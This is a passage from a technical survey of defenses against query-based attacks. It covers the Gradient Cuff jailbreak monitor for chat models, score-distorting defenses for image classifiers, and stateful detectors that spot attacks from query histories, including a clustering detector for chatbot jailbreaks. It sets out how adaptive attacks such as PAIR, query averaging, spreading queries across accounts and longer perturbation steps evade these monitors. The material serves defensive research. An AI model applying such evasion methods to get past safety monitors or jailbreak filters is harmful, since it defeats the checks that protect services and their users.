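| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Both steps, 5% target | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | First step only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | Both steps, 1% target | 53.6% | 1.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | Both steps, 5% target | 74.3% | 3.4% |

The second step improved detection more on Vicuna, which refuses jailbreaks less often and so leaves more for the step to catch. With the 1% target, it raised detection there by 24 percentage points and added almost no false positives.

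These true positive rates include prompts that passed both steps but that the model itself then refused, so they measure the whole system. Vicuna with no monitor already had a rate of 23.3%. The false positive rates are also imprecise, with standard errors of 1.5 and 1.8 percentage points for the two full versions at the 5% target. A test with 100 harmless prompts is too small to distinguish a monitor that would reject 1% of ordinary requests from one that would reject 0.1%.

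Detection varied widely between attacks, from 49.2% for AutoDAN to 100% for Base64 on Vicuna. Hu and colleagues counted every response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of the undetected attacks did no harm. By that count, 76.7% of attacks on unprotected Vicuna succeeded, and Gradient Cuff reduced this to 25.7%. When GPT-4 judged whether the responses were harmful, the figures were 46.4% and 13.0%. The relative reductions are similar, about two-thirds by the first measure and 72% by the second.

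SmoothLLM, an earlier defense, changes random characters in copies of the prompt and takes a vote on the responses. Hu and colleagues gave it 110 copies, so it used as many queries as Gradient Cuff. It detected 76.3% of attacks on LLaMA-2 and 41.3% on Vicuna, with false positive rates of 0.4% and 0%. The fairest comparison is with Gradient Cuff at the 1% false positive target, which detected 79.7% and 53.6%, a small advantage on LLaMA-2 and a moderate one on Vicuna.

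LLaMA-Guard-2, an 8-billion-parameter classifier trained for the task, did about as well. It detected 76.0% of the attacks on LLaMA-2 and 77.3% of those on Vicuna, with 4% false positives in both cases. Its average on LLaMA-2 was lower than Gradient Cuff's because it detected only 4% of Base64 attacks. Averaged over the other five attacks, it detected 90.4% on LLaMA-2 and 82.9% on Vicuna, while Gradient Cuff detected 89.9% and 69.2%. However, the classifier needs safety training data, while Gradient Cuff needs only harmless prompts to set its threshold.

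### More directions or more responses?

A monitor with a fixed number of queries can use them for more directions or for more samples per point. Hu and colleagues compared the two, starting from 10 queries with N = 5 samples per point and P = 1 direction. Raising P to 7, for a total of 40 queries, increased the average true positive rate by 13.7 percentage points. Raising N to 20 instead, also for a total of 40, increased it by only 2.6 points.

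The formula for the relative error explains this. With one direction, the squared length has a relative error of √2, or 141%, from the choice of direction alone, and more responses reduce only the additional noise. With seven directions, the relative error is 53%. A test that starts from one direction therefore favors adding directions, and it doesn't show what is best near the usual setting of N = P = 10.

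A rough calculation can. Let s be the typical change in refusal rate that the monitor needs to detect. If the noise and the changes both roughly follow bell curves, the error of the corrected squared change, relative to s², is about

√(2/P) × (1 + 2p(1 − p)/(Ns²))

With N × P fixed, this is smallest at N = 2p(1 − p)/s², where the noise and the change itself contribute equally to the squared score. For a refusal rate of 10% and Vicuna's threshold of 0.13, the best N is about 11, close to what Hu and colleagues used. For LLaMA-2's threshold of 0.42, it is about 1. A monitor for LLaMA-2 should therefore sample one or two responses per direction and use several times as many directions. It should also sample the original prompt more often, because every difference depends on it.

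### Attacks designed for the monitor

Hu and colleagues also adapted PAIR, TAP and GCG to the defense. On LLaMA-2, detection of PAIR went from 77.0% to 77.8%, of TAP from 95.0% to 89.8%, and of GCG from 98.8% to 98.6%. On Vicuna, detection of TAP and GCG changed by about one percentage point, but detection of PAIR fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. The standard errors were about 5 points with 100 prompts, so that drop is too large to be due to chance.

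The adapted GCG attack, which had full access to the model and knew the monitor's settings, lowered the scores. The median on Vicuna fell from 876 to 636, which means the typical change in refusal rate fell from 0.87 to 0.63, still far above the 0.13 that triggers a rejection. The adapted PAIR attack saw only the protected system's responses, yet it succeeded where GCG failed. Withholding the score and the model's weights is therefore not enough to protect this monitor.

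Gradient Cuff may perform worse under stronger tests. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked four other detectors that use a model's internal signals, with complete knowledge of each one. HiddenDetect, which compares the model's internal state with a typical refusal, detected almost none of the attacks on LLaMA-2 or Vicuna. Gradient Cuff is harder to attack this way because its sampling and phrase check have no exact gradient for the attacker to follow, but an attack like PAIR doesn't need a gradient.

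### Results on newer models

Two other teams have since tested Gradient Cuff on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Wang, Ji et al., 2025, *SoK*; Zhang, Hu et al., 2026, *SelfGrader*). Both report the share of attacks that the monitor lets through, whether or not the model then refuses them.

| Test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Wang and colleagues | Zhang, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected online, let through | 5.8% | 7.1% |
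| GCG, let through | 14.0% | 14.3% |
| AutoDAN, let through | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| DrAttack (splits up the request), let through | 13.0% | 5.8% |
| MultiJail (requests in Bengali), let through | 14.9% | 16.1% |
| TAP, let through | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| LLM-Fuzzer (mutates known jailbreaks), let through | 48.0% | 0% |
| ActorAttack (several turns), let through | 64.8% | 0.3% |
| X-Teaming (several turns, adaptive), let through | 71.0% | 1.0% |
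| Harmless instructions (AlpacaEval), rejected | 8.3% | 24.1% |

The two teams' results nearly agree on most of the single-prompt attacks and disagree completely on the last three attacks in the table. A stricter threshold in the 2026 test would explain why it had three times as many false positives, but the test should then also have caught noticeably more GCG and MultiJail prompts, and it didn't. The teams may have passed conversations to the monitor differently. Until somebody explains the gap, neither result shows how well Gradient Cuff detects attacks that take several turns.

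Gradient Cuff did worse on more recent models. Hu and colleagues found that it detected 99% of attacks on average on Qwen2-7B, but they tested only Base64 and GCG prompts made for Vicuna. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that on Qwen2.5-7B, the successor to Qwen2-7B, it let through 50% of attacks on average, including 98% of ActorAttack attempts, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. On Qwen3.5-9B, it let through every attack and rejected no harmless prompts.

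The Qwen3.5 result probably reflects the phrase check more than the model's safety. Without any defense, Qwen3.5-9B gave harmful answers to only 0.11% of the attacks, so it must have declined or deflected almost all of them. For Gradient Cuff to let them all through, the check must have found refusal phrases in no more than half of the responses to each prompt. If a model declines in words that aren't on the list, f is 1 at every point and the score is zero. The released code also limits responses to 128 tokens by default, so a model that reasons at length before answering might not reach its refusal before the cutoff. A better judge of refusals could fix either problem but would require more computation.

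False positives depend heavily on the kind of request. In the 2026 test on Llama-3-8B, Gradient Cuff rejected 10% of harmless prompts written to sound harmful, 15% of math problems, and 51% of the programming tasks in HumanEval, a standard coding test. Noise from occasional refusals can't easily explain the HumanEval figure, because a model has little reason to refuse an ordinary programming task. The shifts may garble precise instructions, leading the model to apologize for not understanding them, which the phrase check would count as a refusal.

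*Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends reporting a detector's true positive rate for each kind of attack at a strict false positive rate, such as 1%, along with its actual false positive rate on traffic like the deployed system's. Gradient Cuff's closest figures are its detection rates of 79.7% and 53.6% at the 1% target, but Hu and colleagues measured the corresponding false positives on prompts from the same source as those used to set the threshold.

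## Can a service spoil the attacker's estimates?

A service can add noise to the scores it returns, which adds variance to an attacker's gradient estimate, or distort them consistently, which adds bias. Averaging repeated queries reduces variance but not bias. In tests on image classifiers, both methods block many standard score-based attacks. They are less effective against attacks designed to counter them, and most versions have no effect on an attacker who uses only labels.

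### Adding noise to the input

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyze a service that adds Gaussian noise to every image before classifying it. The noise has a standard deviation of ν in each pixel value. An attacker who asks for the scores at x + μu and x gets those for two slightly different images, so the estimated slope is

[f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)] / μ

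where v₁ and v₂ are new random directions.

Suppose f is nearly linear around x and its gradient has length G. The noise then shifts each value by an amount that follows a bell curve with variance ν²G². As with any noisy values, the noise variance of the slope is twice this, divided by μ²:

2(ν/μ)²G²

The choice of direction already gives the slope a variance of G², so the noise multiplies the variance of the gradient estimate by about 1 + 2(ν/μ)², regardless of the dimension d.

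An attacker can repeat both queries M times and average the results. If the errors are independent, this cuts the noise variance by a factor of M, because summing M errors multiplies the variance by M and dividing the sum by M divides it by M².

One of Qin and colleagues' tests used ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, for pixel values between 0 and 1. The noise variance is then 800G², and reducing it to G² takes 800 repeats, or 1,600 queries per slope instead of 2. With a longer step of μ = 0.02, two repeats are enough. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, one gradient-estimation attack almost never failed when μ and ν were both 0.01. But steps can be too long. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rates of two such attacks from about 5% to 23% and 26%.

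Repeating queries doesn't reduce the total number needed in a search that adds up many small steps. The number of steps is proportional to the variance, so in this example the total number of queries is proportional to M × (1 + 800/M), or M + 800. This total is lowest with no repeats, because trying a new direction averages out the noise as well as a repeat does and also provides new information.

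With a limit of 10,000 queries on ImageNet, repeating each query 10 times instead of once raised the failure rate of a gradient-estimation attack from 76% to 78%. The same change lowered the failure rate of Square Attack, a random search, from 35% to 17%. Square Attack uses a single comparison to decide whether to keep each modification, so one misleadingly low score can make it reject real improvements afterwards.

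Qin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of queries an attack needs to get close to a stationary point. The bound is proportional to (ν/μ + 0.71)², so a ratio of 20 multiplies it by about 860, close to the factor of 801 from the linear calculation. However, an upper bound only shows how many queries are enough for the attacker, and a defender needs to know how many are necessary. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) makes the same criticism.

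### What averaging recovers

If the noise a service adds to its scores averages zero, an attacker can recover the true scores by averaging the results of repeated queries. *Output Randomization* (2021) found that an attacker with full access to the model could overcome this kind of defense by averaging a small number of samples.

If a service adds noise to the input, even unlimited repeats of a query reveal only the blurred function f_ν(x), which is the average of f(x + νv), and not f itself. Blurring may leave the gradient unchanged. For example, blurring x² + 3y gives x² + 3y + ν², which has the same gradient. The gradient changes only where the curvature varies over the width of the noise, such as near a kink.

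Qin and colleagues' bound for repeated queries contains a term of order ν⁴d³/μ² that does not shrink as the number of repeats M grows, and they conclude that averaging has a limited effect. The term seems to come from the method of proof. With unlimited averaging, the attacker has exact values of f_ν, the blurred version of f. Since f_ν is at least as smooth as f, the usual bounds for exact values apply. The service also classifies noisy images, so an image that fools the blurred classifier will often fool the service. Against unlimited averaging, the noise therefore protects the model only if the blurred classifier is harder to fool than the original one.

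The noise also makes the classifier less accurate. With ν = 0.02, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet. When Qin and colleagues tuned Square Attack to the defense, the noise stopped only 12% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. Combining stronger noise with adversarial training stopped 73% and 39%, compared with 50% and 16% for adversarial training alone. Accuracy with the combined defense was 87.4% on CIFAR-10 and 58.2% on ImageNet.

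*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness whenever possible, because it can make a model more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. If noise makes a service mislabel an image 2% of the time, submitting the image 100 times gives an 87% chance of at least one wrong label.

### Scaling the scores at random

Random logit scaling adds variance without changing any labels. Logits are the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. For each query, the service draws a random number, for example between 0.5 and 10, and multiplies all the logits by it. This keeps the classes in order but raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power of that number. If the true probabilities of two classes are 60% and 40%, the service can report anywhere from 55% to 98% for the top class.

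Dashtbani and colleagues tested this defense with Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Without a defense, the attack succeeded every time and took 115 queries on average. With the defense, raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 queries increased the success rate only from 51% to 56%. They interpret this as real robustness rather than a delay, but their test of averaging suggests otherwise. When the attack averaged 100 responses per point, it succeeded on 74% of images, with an average of 2,195 queries per success. Extra queries did little for the standard attack because it was stuck, but they helped when used for averaging.

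Random scaling was still a better defense than input noise. Against input noise with ν = 0.01, attackers reached a 97% success rate by averaging 25 responses per point.

### Reversing the apparent slope

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defense called AAA that biases the attacker's estimates. Score-based attacks usually try to shrink the correct label's lead over the runner-up. AAA divides the possible leads, measured in logits, into intervals of length 6 and reverses the order within each interval. It reports a true lead of 5 as 1 and a true lead of 4 as 2. An attacker who reduces the true lead from 5 to 4 therefore sees the reported lead grow from 1 to 2 and discards the change. The reported lead stays positive, so the label doesn't change.

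The service then looks for logits that give the chosen lead while keeping the reported confidence accurate. Confidence is accurate, or calibrated, if, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, AAA reduced the average calibration error from 3.5% to 2.5%. After Square Attack made up to 2,500 queries per image, accuracy was 80.6% with AAA and 0.1% without it. The defense increased computing time per image from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds.

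An attacker who knows the slope is reversed can learn as much from it as from the true slope. When Chen and colleagues made the attack search in the opposite direction, accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81% to 57%. They also designed a version in which the reported lead follows a sine-like curve that both rises and falls, and accuracy stayed at 76% or higher against the attacks they tried.

That version did worse in longer tests. Dashtbani and colleagues used an attack that changes direction when it stops making progress, which raised the success rate from 46% to 81% with an average of 2,946 queries. Fu and colleagues independently tested a similar attack limited to 2,500 queries. On three ImageNet classifiers, it lowered accuracy from 52% to 37%, from 62% to 42%, and from 71% to 56%.

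Fu and colleagues' own method, Dashed Line Defense, breaks the curve into many short pieces that alternate between rising and falling, so neither search direction is reliable. They prove that this makes the success rate of a standard attack exponentially small, even with unlimited queries. For example, if no step changes the lead by more than 1 and half of the pieces rise, the success rate for intervals of length 6 is at most 1/32, or about 3%. The proof uses a randomized version of the defense and assumes that the initial lead is at least one full interval. In practice, the standard attack succeeded on 28% of images for one classifier, so these conditions must often fail.

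In Fu and colleagues' tests of this defense, the lowest accuracies on the three classifiers were 61%, 66% and 81%. These came from an attack that sometimes accepts worse images at random, which works poorly even without a defense. It reduced the undefended first classifier's accuracy to 58%, whereas the standard attack reduced it to 1.6%. The defense therefore raised that classifier's accuracy against this attack by only about 3 percentage points. A more efficient attack that also tolerates misleading scores could reduce accuracy much further.

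### Gradient Confusion

Javeri and colleagues (October 2026) choose the returned scores by considering the gradient that an attacker would infer from them. Let ŷ be the model's true probabilities and ỹ the ones the service returns, and let f and f̃ be the lead of the top class over the runner-up in each. Gradient Confusion aims to

minimize ⟨∇f(x), ∇f̃(x)⟩ subject to ‖ŷ − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, zero if they are perpendicular and negative if they are opposed. The constraint limits the total change across all the probabilities. Javeri and colleagues set ξ to 0.5, which lets the service move up to a quarter of the total probability between classes. The service must also return valid probabilities and keep the top label.

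The exact problem is circular, because the gradient of f̃ depends on how the service would change its answers for nearby images. Javeri and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the returned logits respond to the image in almost the same way as the true logits. They calculate a target direction that opposes the true gradient, using the model's Jacobian, the table of slopes of every logit with respect to every pixel value. The service then searches for probabilities whose implied gradient is closest to the target. For ImageNet, it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities.

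The approximation is unlikely to reverse the gradient completely. Whatever probabilities the service returns, raising the top class's logit increases its lead, and raising any other logit reduces that lead or leaves it unchanged. This is true of both f and f̃, so their gradients usually point in broadly similar directions.

Javeri and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between the apparent and true gradients was about 25 to 28 degrees. On ImageNet, they report angles from about 25 to 84 degrees. The apparent gradient differs substantially in direction from the true one, but a small enough step against it would still reduce the true lead.

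### What the two theorems prove

Both theorems describe a service that returns the true scores with probability p and the altered ones otherwise, choosing independently for each query. The actual defense always returns altered scores, so p = 0.

The theorem for gradient-estimation attacks assumes that the slopes of f and f̃ are limited and that their values differ by at most a small constant. After T steps,

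p × (average of ‖∇f‖²) + (1 − p) × (average of ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩) ≤ C/√T

where both functions are blurred over the attacker's step length, and C depends on the dimension, the slopes and p. If the inner product is negative, the inequality allows ‖∇f‖² to stay large, so the attacker loses the guarantee of approaching a stationary point. Losing a guarantee doesn't prove that the attack will fail or need more queries. When p = 0, the first term disappears and the inequality no longer directly limits the size of the true gradient. Also, at the angles that Javeri and colleagues report, the inner product is positive, which tightens the limit when p is above zero.

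The theorem for random search is more useful to a defender because it gives a lower bound. It assumes Gaussian search directions and gradients that change gradually. The chance that a comparison misleads the attacker is at least

(1 − p)² × [θ/π − (μd/√(2π)) × (L/G + L̃/G̃)]

Here θ is the angle, in radians, between the two gradients. L and G are the curvature limit and gradient length for f, and L̃ and G̃ are the same quantities for f̃. With p = 0 and a very short step, an angle of 50 degrees makes at least 28% of comparisons wrong, and an angle of 28 degrees makes at least 16% wrong.

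The subtracted term grows with μd, so the guarantee holds only when the step size μ is tiny. For an ImageNet input with L = G and L̃ = G̃, the guarantee for an angle of 50 degrees disappears once μ exceeds about two millionths, and Square Attack takes far longer steps than that.

A search that gets 84% of its comparisons right should still make progress, so the angle alone probably doesn't explain the measured protection. On CIFAR-10, Gradient Confusion lowered Square Attack's success rate from 99% to 31%. The successful attacks took an average of 11 queries, compared with 112 without a defense. Most of them must have succeeded almost immediately, while the failed attacks got stuck, possibly because of jumps or false minimums in the returned scores.

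### How the defenses compare

Javeri and colleagues compared the defenses on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a limit of 1,000 queries per image. The middle columns of the table show the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last column, measured on ImageNet, shows the average sum of the changes in all the probabilities, which can be at most 2.

| Defense | Accuracy loss | Square Attack | SignHunter | Random directions with prior knowledge | BruSLe | Change in scores |
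|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 79.8% | – |
| Noise on the input | 1% | 80.5% | 66.5% | 41.5% | 82.9% | 0.11 |
| Noise on the logits | 0.6% | 64.1% | 38.8% | 47.7% | 68.6% | 0.26 |
| Random logit scaling | 0% | 47.3% | 21.1% | 25.1% | 51.8% | 0.33 |
| AAA, sine version | 0.1% | 43.4% | 32.1% | 38.1% | 66.8% | 0.28 |
| Gradient Confusion | 0% | 30.7% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 38.6% | 0.58 |

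Three of these four attacks succeeded least often against Gradient Confusion, but it also distorted the scores most, nearly twice as much as random scaling. The comparison therefore doesn't show which defense protects best for the same distortion. The average change of 0.58 is above the limit of 0.5, probably because the service rescales the probabilities and restores the top label after the optimization.

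Its advantage was smaller on ImageNet. On ViT-B/16, AAA held Square Attack to 26.7% and SignHunter to 15.1%, compared with 33.8% and 21.4% for Gradient Confusion. AAA also did best against Square Attack on ResNet-50.

Javeri and colleagues then tried two adaptive versions of Square Attack on ViT-B/16. One averages ten responses per point, and the other changes direction when it gets stuck.

| Defense | Averaging | Changing direction | Higher of the two |
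|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Random logit scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

The ordinary attack succeeded against Gradient Confusion 33.8% of the time, more often than either adaptive version. So the last column, which is presented as the worst case and in which Gradient Confusion does best, does not show its worst result. With about 1,000 images, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so 33.8% is not clearly better than random scaling's 36.2%.

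Neither adaptive attack was designed for Gradient Confusion. Averaging is meant for random defenses, but Gradient Confusion always returns the same scores for the same image, so averaging wastes nine of every ten queries. Changing direction is meant for AAA. The 30.1% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the defense would perform against an attack designed for it.

### The cost to users and the limits of protection

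Distorted scores are less useful to ordinary users. Dashtbani and colleagues note that making medical decisions and detecting unfamiliar inputs depend on accurate confidence. In their tests, random scaling raised the average calibration error from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%, depending on the range. AAA avoids this problem by adjusting the confidence as part of the defense. Gradient Confusion increases computing time by about 15% and needs access to the model's gradients, while AAA and random scaling need only its logits.

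These defenses change the scores but keep the label, so label-only attacks work as well as before. On an undefended ResNet-50, the label-only attack in *RayS* needed about eight times as many queries as Square Attack. An attacker who can make roughly that many queries can ignore the scores, no matter how misleading they are. Input noise does affect label-only attacks because it changes some labels near the decision boundary, but those changes also reduce accuracy.

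Shaping the scores also doesn't help against attackers who develop their inputs on a similar open model, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge for AAA. If a chatbot returns only text, the service has no probabilities to alter. It could make the responses more random, but an attacker who needs only one successful response can keep resending the prompt.

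## Can a service recognise an attack from its queries?

Estimating a gradient takes many nearly identical inputs, which ordinary users rarely send to an image classifier. A service that stores past queries can detect this pattern without judging whether any single input is harmful. This approach, called stateful detection, works well against standard attacks on image classifiers. It is harder to use for chatbots, whose users often ask similar questions, and against attackers with many accounts.

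### Why finite differences leave a trace

With Gaussian directions, each perturbed query lies about μ√d from the starting image. For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072), a step of μ = 0.001 gives a distance of about 0.055. Ordinary images are much farther apart. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) measured the average distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to its 50 nearest neighbors. For 99.9% of the images, that average was above 5.07, about 90 times the distance between a perturbed query and its starting image.

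Random search leaves a similar trace because the perturbation is limited. With a maximum change of 0.05 per colour value in each pixel, every allowed CIFAR-10 image is within a Euclidean distance of about 2.8 from the original.

### Counting the cost in accounts

Chen, Carlini and Wagner propose a detector that keeps a separate query history for each account. A small neural network converts every image into 256 numbers. It learns to place altered copies of an image, such as rotated or brightened ones, close together and different images far apart. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar queries in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account and clears its history. They set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the training images if they were sent as queries.

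They assume that every new account requires something from the attacker, such as a phone number or a credit card, and measure an attack's cost by the number of accounts it loses. The label-only attack that Ilyas and colleagues based on gradient estimation took 325,200 queries on average and lost 6,377 accounts. The Boundary Attack, which follows the decision boundary without estimating a gradient, took 14,720 queries and lost 288 accounts. Both attacks eventually succeeded every time.

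In both cases, the attacker lost one account for every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so it detected these attacks almost as early as it could. At this rate, attacks that need fewer queries also lose fewer accounts. The label-only attack in *RayS* averaged 574 queries on ImageNet, so it would lose about 11 accounts if the detector worked equally well against it.

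Spreading the queries over many accounts from the start costs about the same. At 50 queries per account, no account builds up enough history for the detector to flag it, and the 14,720-query attack needs 295 accounts. Keeping a separate history for each account therefore forces attackers to use a new account every 50 queries, which deters them only if accounts are expensive.

An attacker with a single account could wait for old queries to expire. But if the service kept queries for 100 hours, the attack that Chen, Carlini and Wagner considered most effective against their detector would take over a year this way, because it triggered 97 detections. At Google's rate limit at the time, 100 hours of nonstop queries from one user would take up 5.5 gigabytes when encoded.

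### Comparing queries across all accounts

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that attackers can easily get more accounts. Its detector compares each query with earlier ones from every account and rejects it if it is too similar to any of them.

It first rounds each pixel value, which ranges from 0 to 255, to a multiple of 50 and reads the image as one row of values. It then computes a hash, a code that looks random, for every run of 20 consecutive values (50 for larger images). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs. The detector keeps the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order as the image's fingerprint, and flags a query if more than 25 of these hashes also appear in an earlier query's fingerprint.

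Changing one rounded value alters at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, or about 0.3 of the 50 hashes on average, so nearly identical images have nearly identical fingerprints. The hashes include a secret random value, so attackers can't calculate fingerprints themselves. The service finds matches by looking up 50 hashes in a table, which takes about the same time however many queries it has stored.

In tests on four image datasets, Blacklight detected every attack and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. It detected the Boundary Attack after 19 to 48 queries on average. It detected the other attacks after 2 to 7 queries on average and flagged at least 95% of their queries. When the service rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

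Li, Shan and colleagues also report that the 2019 detector flagged less than 2% of attack queries. This is mostly because the detector clears its history after each detection and needs 50 more queries before it can flag another, so it can flag at most about one in 51. In their comparison, 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded against it, but the attacker could continue after every detection without penalty, while the detector depends on bans being expensive.

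Attacks that use fewer queries give a detector less evidence. When Li, Shan and colleagues kept only 10 evenly spaced queries from each attack, Blacklight detected between 31% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the attack method. No detector of this kind can stop an attack that succeeds on its first query, as Square Attack did on at least half of the images for VGG-16.

### Longer steps are harder to detect but less accurate

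A perturbed query lies at a distance of μ√d from the original image, and the bias bound for gradient estimates is L times that distance, or μL√d. An attacker who increases the step μ to make queries less alike therefore increases the bias bound in the same proportion.

The step length μ affects how often Blacklight finds a match. As a rough estimate, if pixel values are spread evenly between the rounding points, a step of μ = 0.001 changes about 0.4% of the rounded values, and 92% of the 20-value runs keep their hash. At μ = 0.01, about 4% of the values change and only 44% of the runs keep their hash, usually too few for a match. A long attack is still likely to be detected, because one match is enough. If each query had an independent 5% chance of a match, 100 queries would produce at least one match 99% of the time. However, rejecting only the matching queries would barely slow the attack.

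Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove a limit on detectors that flag a query if its encoding is within a distance τ of an earlier one. They assume that encoding multiplies the distance between two images by a factor between K_L and K_U. Let M be the average distance between two ordinary images, and α the chance that the detector wrongly matches them. The detection rate for a Gaussian perturbation μu is then at most the probability that

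‖μu‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − α)

The proof first shows that τ can be at most K_U × M/(1 − α), because a larger τ would match too many ordinary images. It then shows that a perturbed query always escapes detection if it is farther than τ/K_L from the original. In high dimensions, the perturbation's length is almost always close to μ√d, so the bound falls sharply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as μ√d passes the right-hand side.

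The bound is too loose to predict how a real detector will perform. Even with K_U = K_L, it limits detection only when perturbed images are about as far from the original as ordinary images are from each other. Reducing α from 1% to 0.1% lowers the right-hand side by less than 1%.

The false match rate α is also a rate per pair of images, but a service compares each new query with every query it has stored. If the comparisons were independent, a service with a million stored queries and an α of one in a million would falsely match about 63% of ordinary queries.

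Hooda and colleagues found a clearer trade-off when they tested Blacklight and PIHA, a similar detector with a different kind of fingerprint. Catching more perturbed images always meant flagging more ordinary ones, and longer steps made this trade-off worse for the service. But longer steps also made the attacker's gradient estimates worse, so they did less to increase the classifier's loss.

Noisy values make an attack easier to spot, because the attacker has to average away the noise with repeated or nearly identical queries. By default, the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues estimates scores at four points for each gradient estimate, using 50 queries in a tiny region around each point, or 200 very similar queries in total. Chen, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack still worked reasonably often when the region was 64 times as wide. Even then, the average distance to neighboring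 queries was 2.32, well below the 5.07 that separates most ordinary images. A service that adds noise to its answers, as in the previous section, may therefore also make attacks easier to detect.

### Telling an attack from a video

Similar images don't always come from an attack. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) submitted the frames of 100 face videos as queries, and Blacklight flagged 31.7% of them.

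Their own detector flagged 0.23%. It links each query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. An attack that estimates gradients sends a burst of queries around one point, takes a step, and sends another burst, so its linked queries form a distinctive tree. Ordinary queries mostly stay unlinked. The detector adds up the similarities within each linked group and looks for unusually high totals. A small neural network then examines the shape of suspicious groups of more than 15 queries.

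When 1% of queries came from attacks, this method caught 96% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged 0.04% of the ordinary ones. However, Li, Zhang and colleagues trained the network on examples of the six attacks they tested it on, so it may do worse on unfamiliar attacks.

Blacklight caught 71% in the same tests because it missed most of the queries from two of the attacks. On ImageNet, it caught 3% of the Boundary Attack's queries, compared with 95% in its original evaluation. This may be because the attack in the original evaluation aimed for a particular wrong label, while the later one accepted any wrong label.

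Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, use the model's answers as well as the images. They group similar queries, then examine how the model's confidence changes within each group of at least 15. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the confidence values tend to be correlated from one query to the next. They expect no such correlation in ordinary camera images, and they use a standard statistical test to distinguish attacks from ordinary use.

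The test mixed 50 attack queries with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. On average, the method caught nearly all of the attack queries. It wrongly flagged none of the other images on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, compared with 31% and 42% for Blacklight. A false positive rate of 6% would be far too high for most services. The stills were shuffled, which removes any natural trend. However, the method also flagged none of 100 further sequences of successive stills on either dataset. A scene that changes steadily, such as a street at dusk, might be harder to tell from an attack.

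All four detectors are cheap to run, though the times in the table come from different machines.

| Detector | Average queries before detection | Storage | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Carlini and Wagner | About 51 | 512 bytes per query | Grows with the number of stored queries |
| Blacklight | 2 to 7 for most attacks | About 1,600 bytes per query | A few milliseconds with 100,000 stored queries |
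| Li, Zhang and colleagues | About 20 | The 20 most suspicious groups in memory, the rest on disk | 2 to 15 milliseconds |
| Lee and colleagues | Up to 20 on CIFAR-10, 45 on ImageNet | At most about 25 megabytes in total | 2 to 5 milliseconds |

### Detecting attacks on chatbots

Text needs a different measure of similarity. Two prompts can mean the same thing but share few words, so a fingerprint of the exact text would miss a paraphrase. Comparing prompts by meaning catches it but also groups together ordinary users who ask about the same topic. A service therefore has to judge whether a group of similar prompts is harmful.

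Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a detector that looks for attacks by grouping similar prompts. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then adds the prompt to the most similar existing group, or starts a new group if none is similar enough. Once a group has five prompts, a language model checks whether a sample of them looks like an attack. If it does, the service rejects every later prompt that falls into that group, from any account.

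The tests used 35 harmful requests and two automated attacks whose only feedback is whether the service blocked each prompt. Neither attack estimates a gradient, but both send long series of similar prompts. The detector reduced the success rate of Boundary Point Jailbreaking from 77% to 0%, and that of PAIR from 80% to 9%, compared with judging each prompt separately. The tests included no ordinary traffic, so they don't show how well the detector distinguishes attackers from other users who ask similar questions.

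Adaptive attacks have weakened stateful detectors for both images and text. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, image attacks had an average success rate of 78% against Blacklight. In tests by Sabolić and colleagues, attacks on the chatbot detector had success rates of up to 100%. The query provenance method limited the same image attacks to a 4% success rate, but that attack strategy was older than the method.

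Query histories also help against people who split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that many existing defenses handle this poorly and that stateful defenses, which keep track of earlier queries, show promise. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), all nine models tested were better monitors when given all earlier messages than when given only the latest one. With Llama 3.1 70B, the chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one rose from 90.4% to 96.8%.

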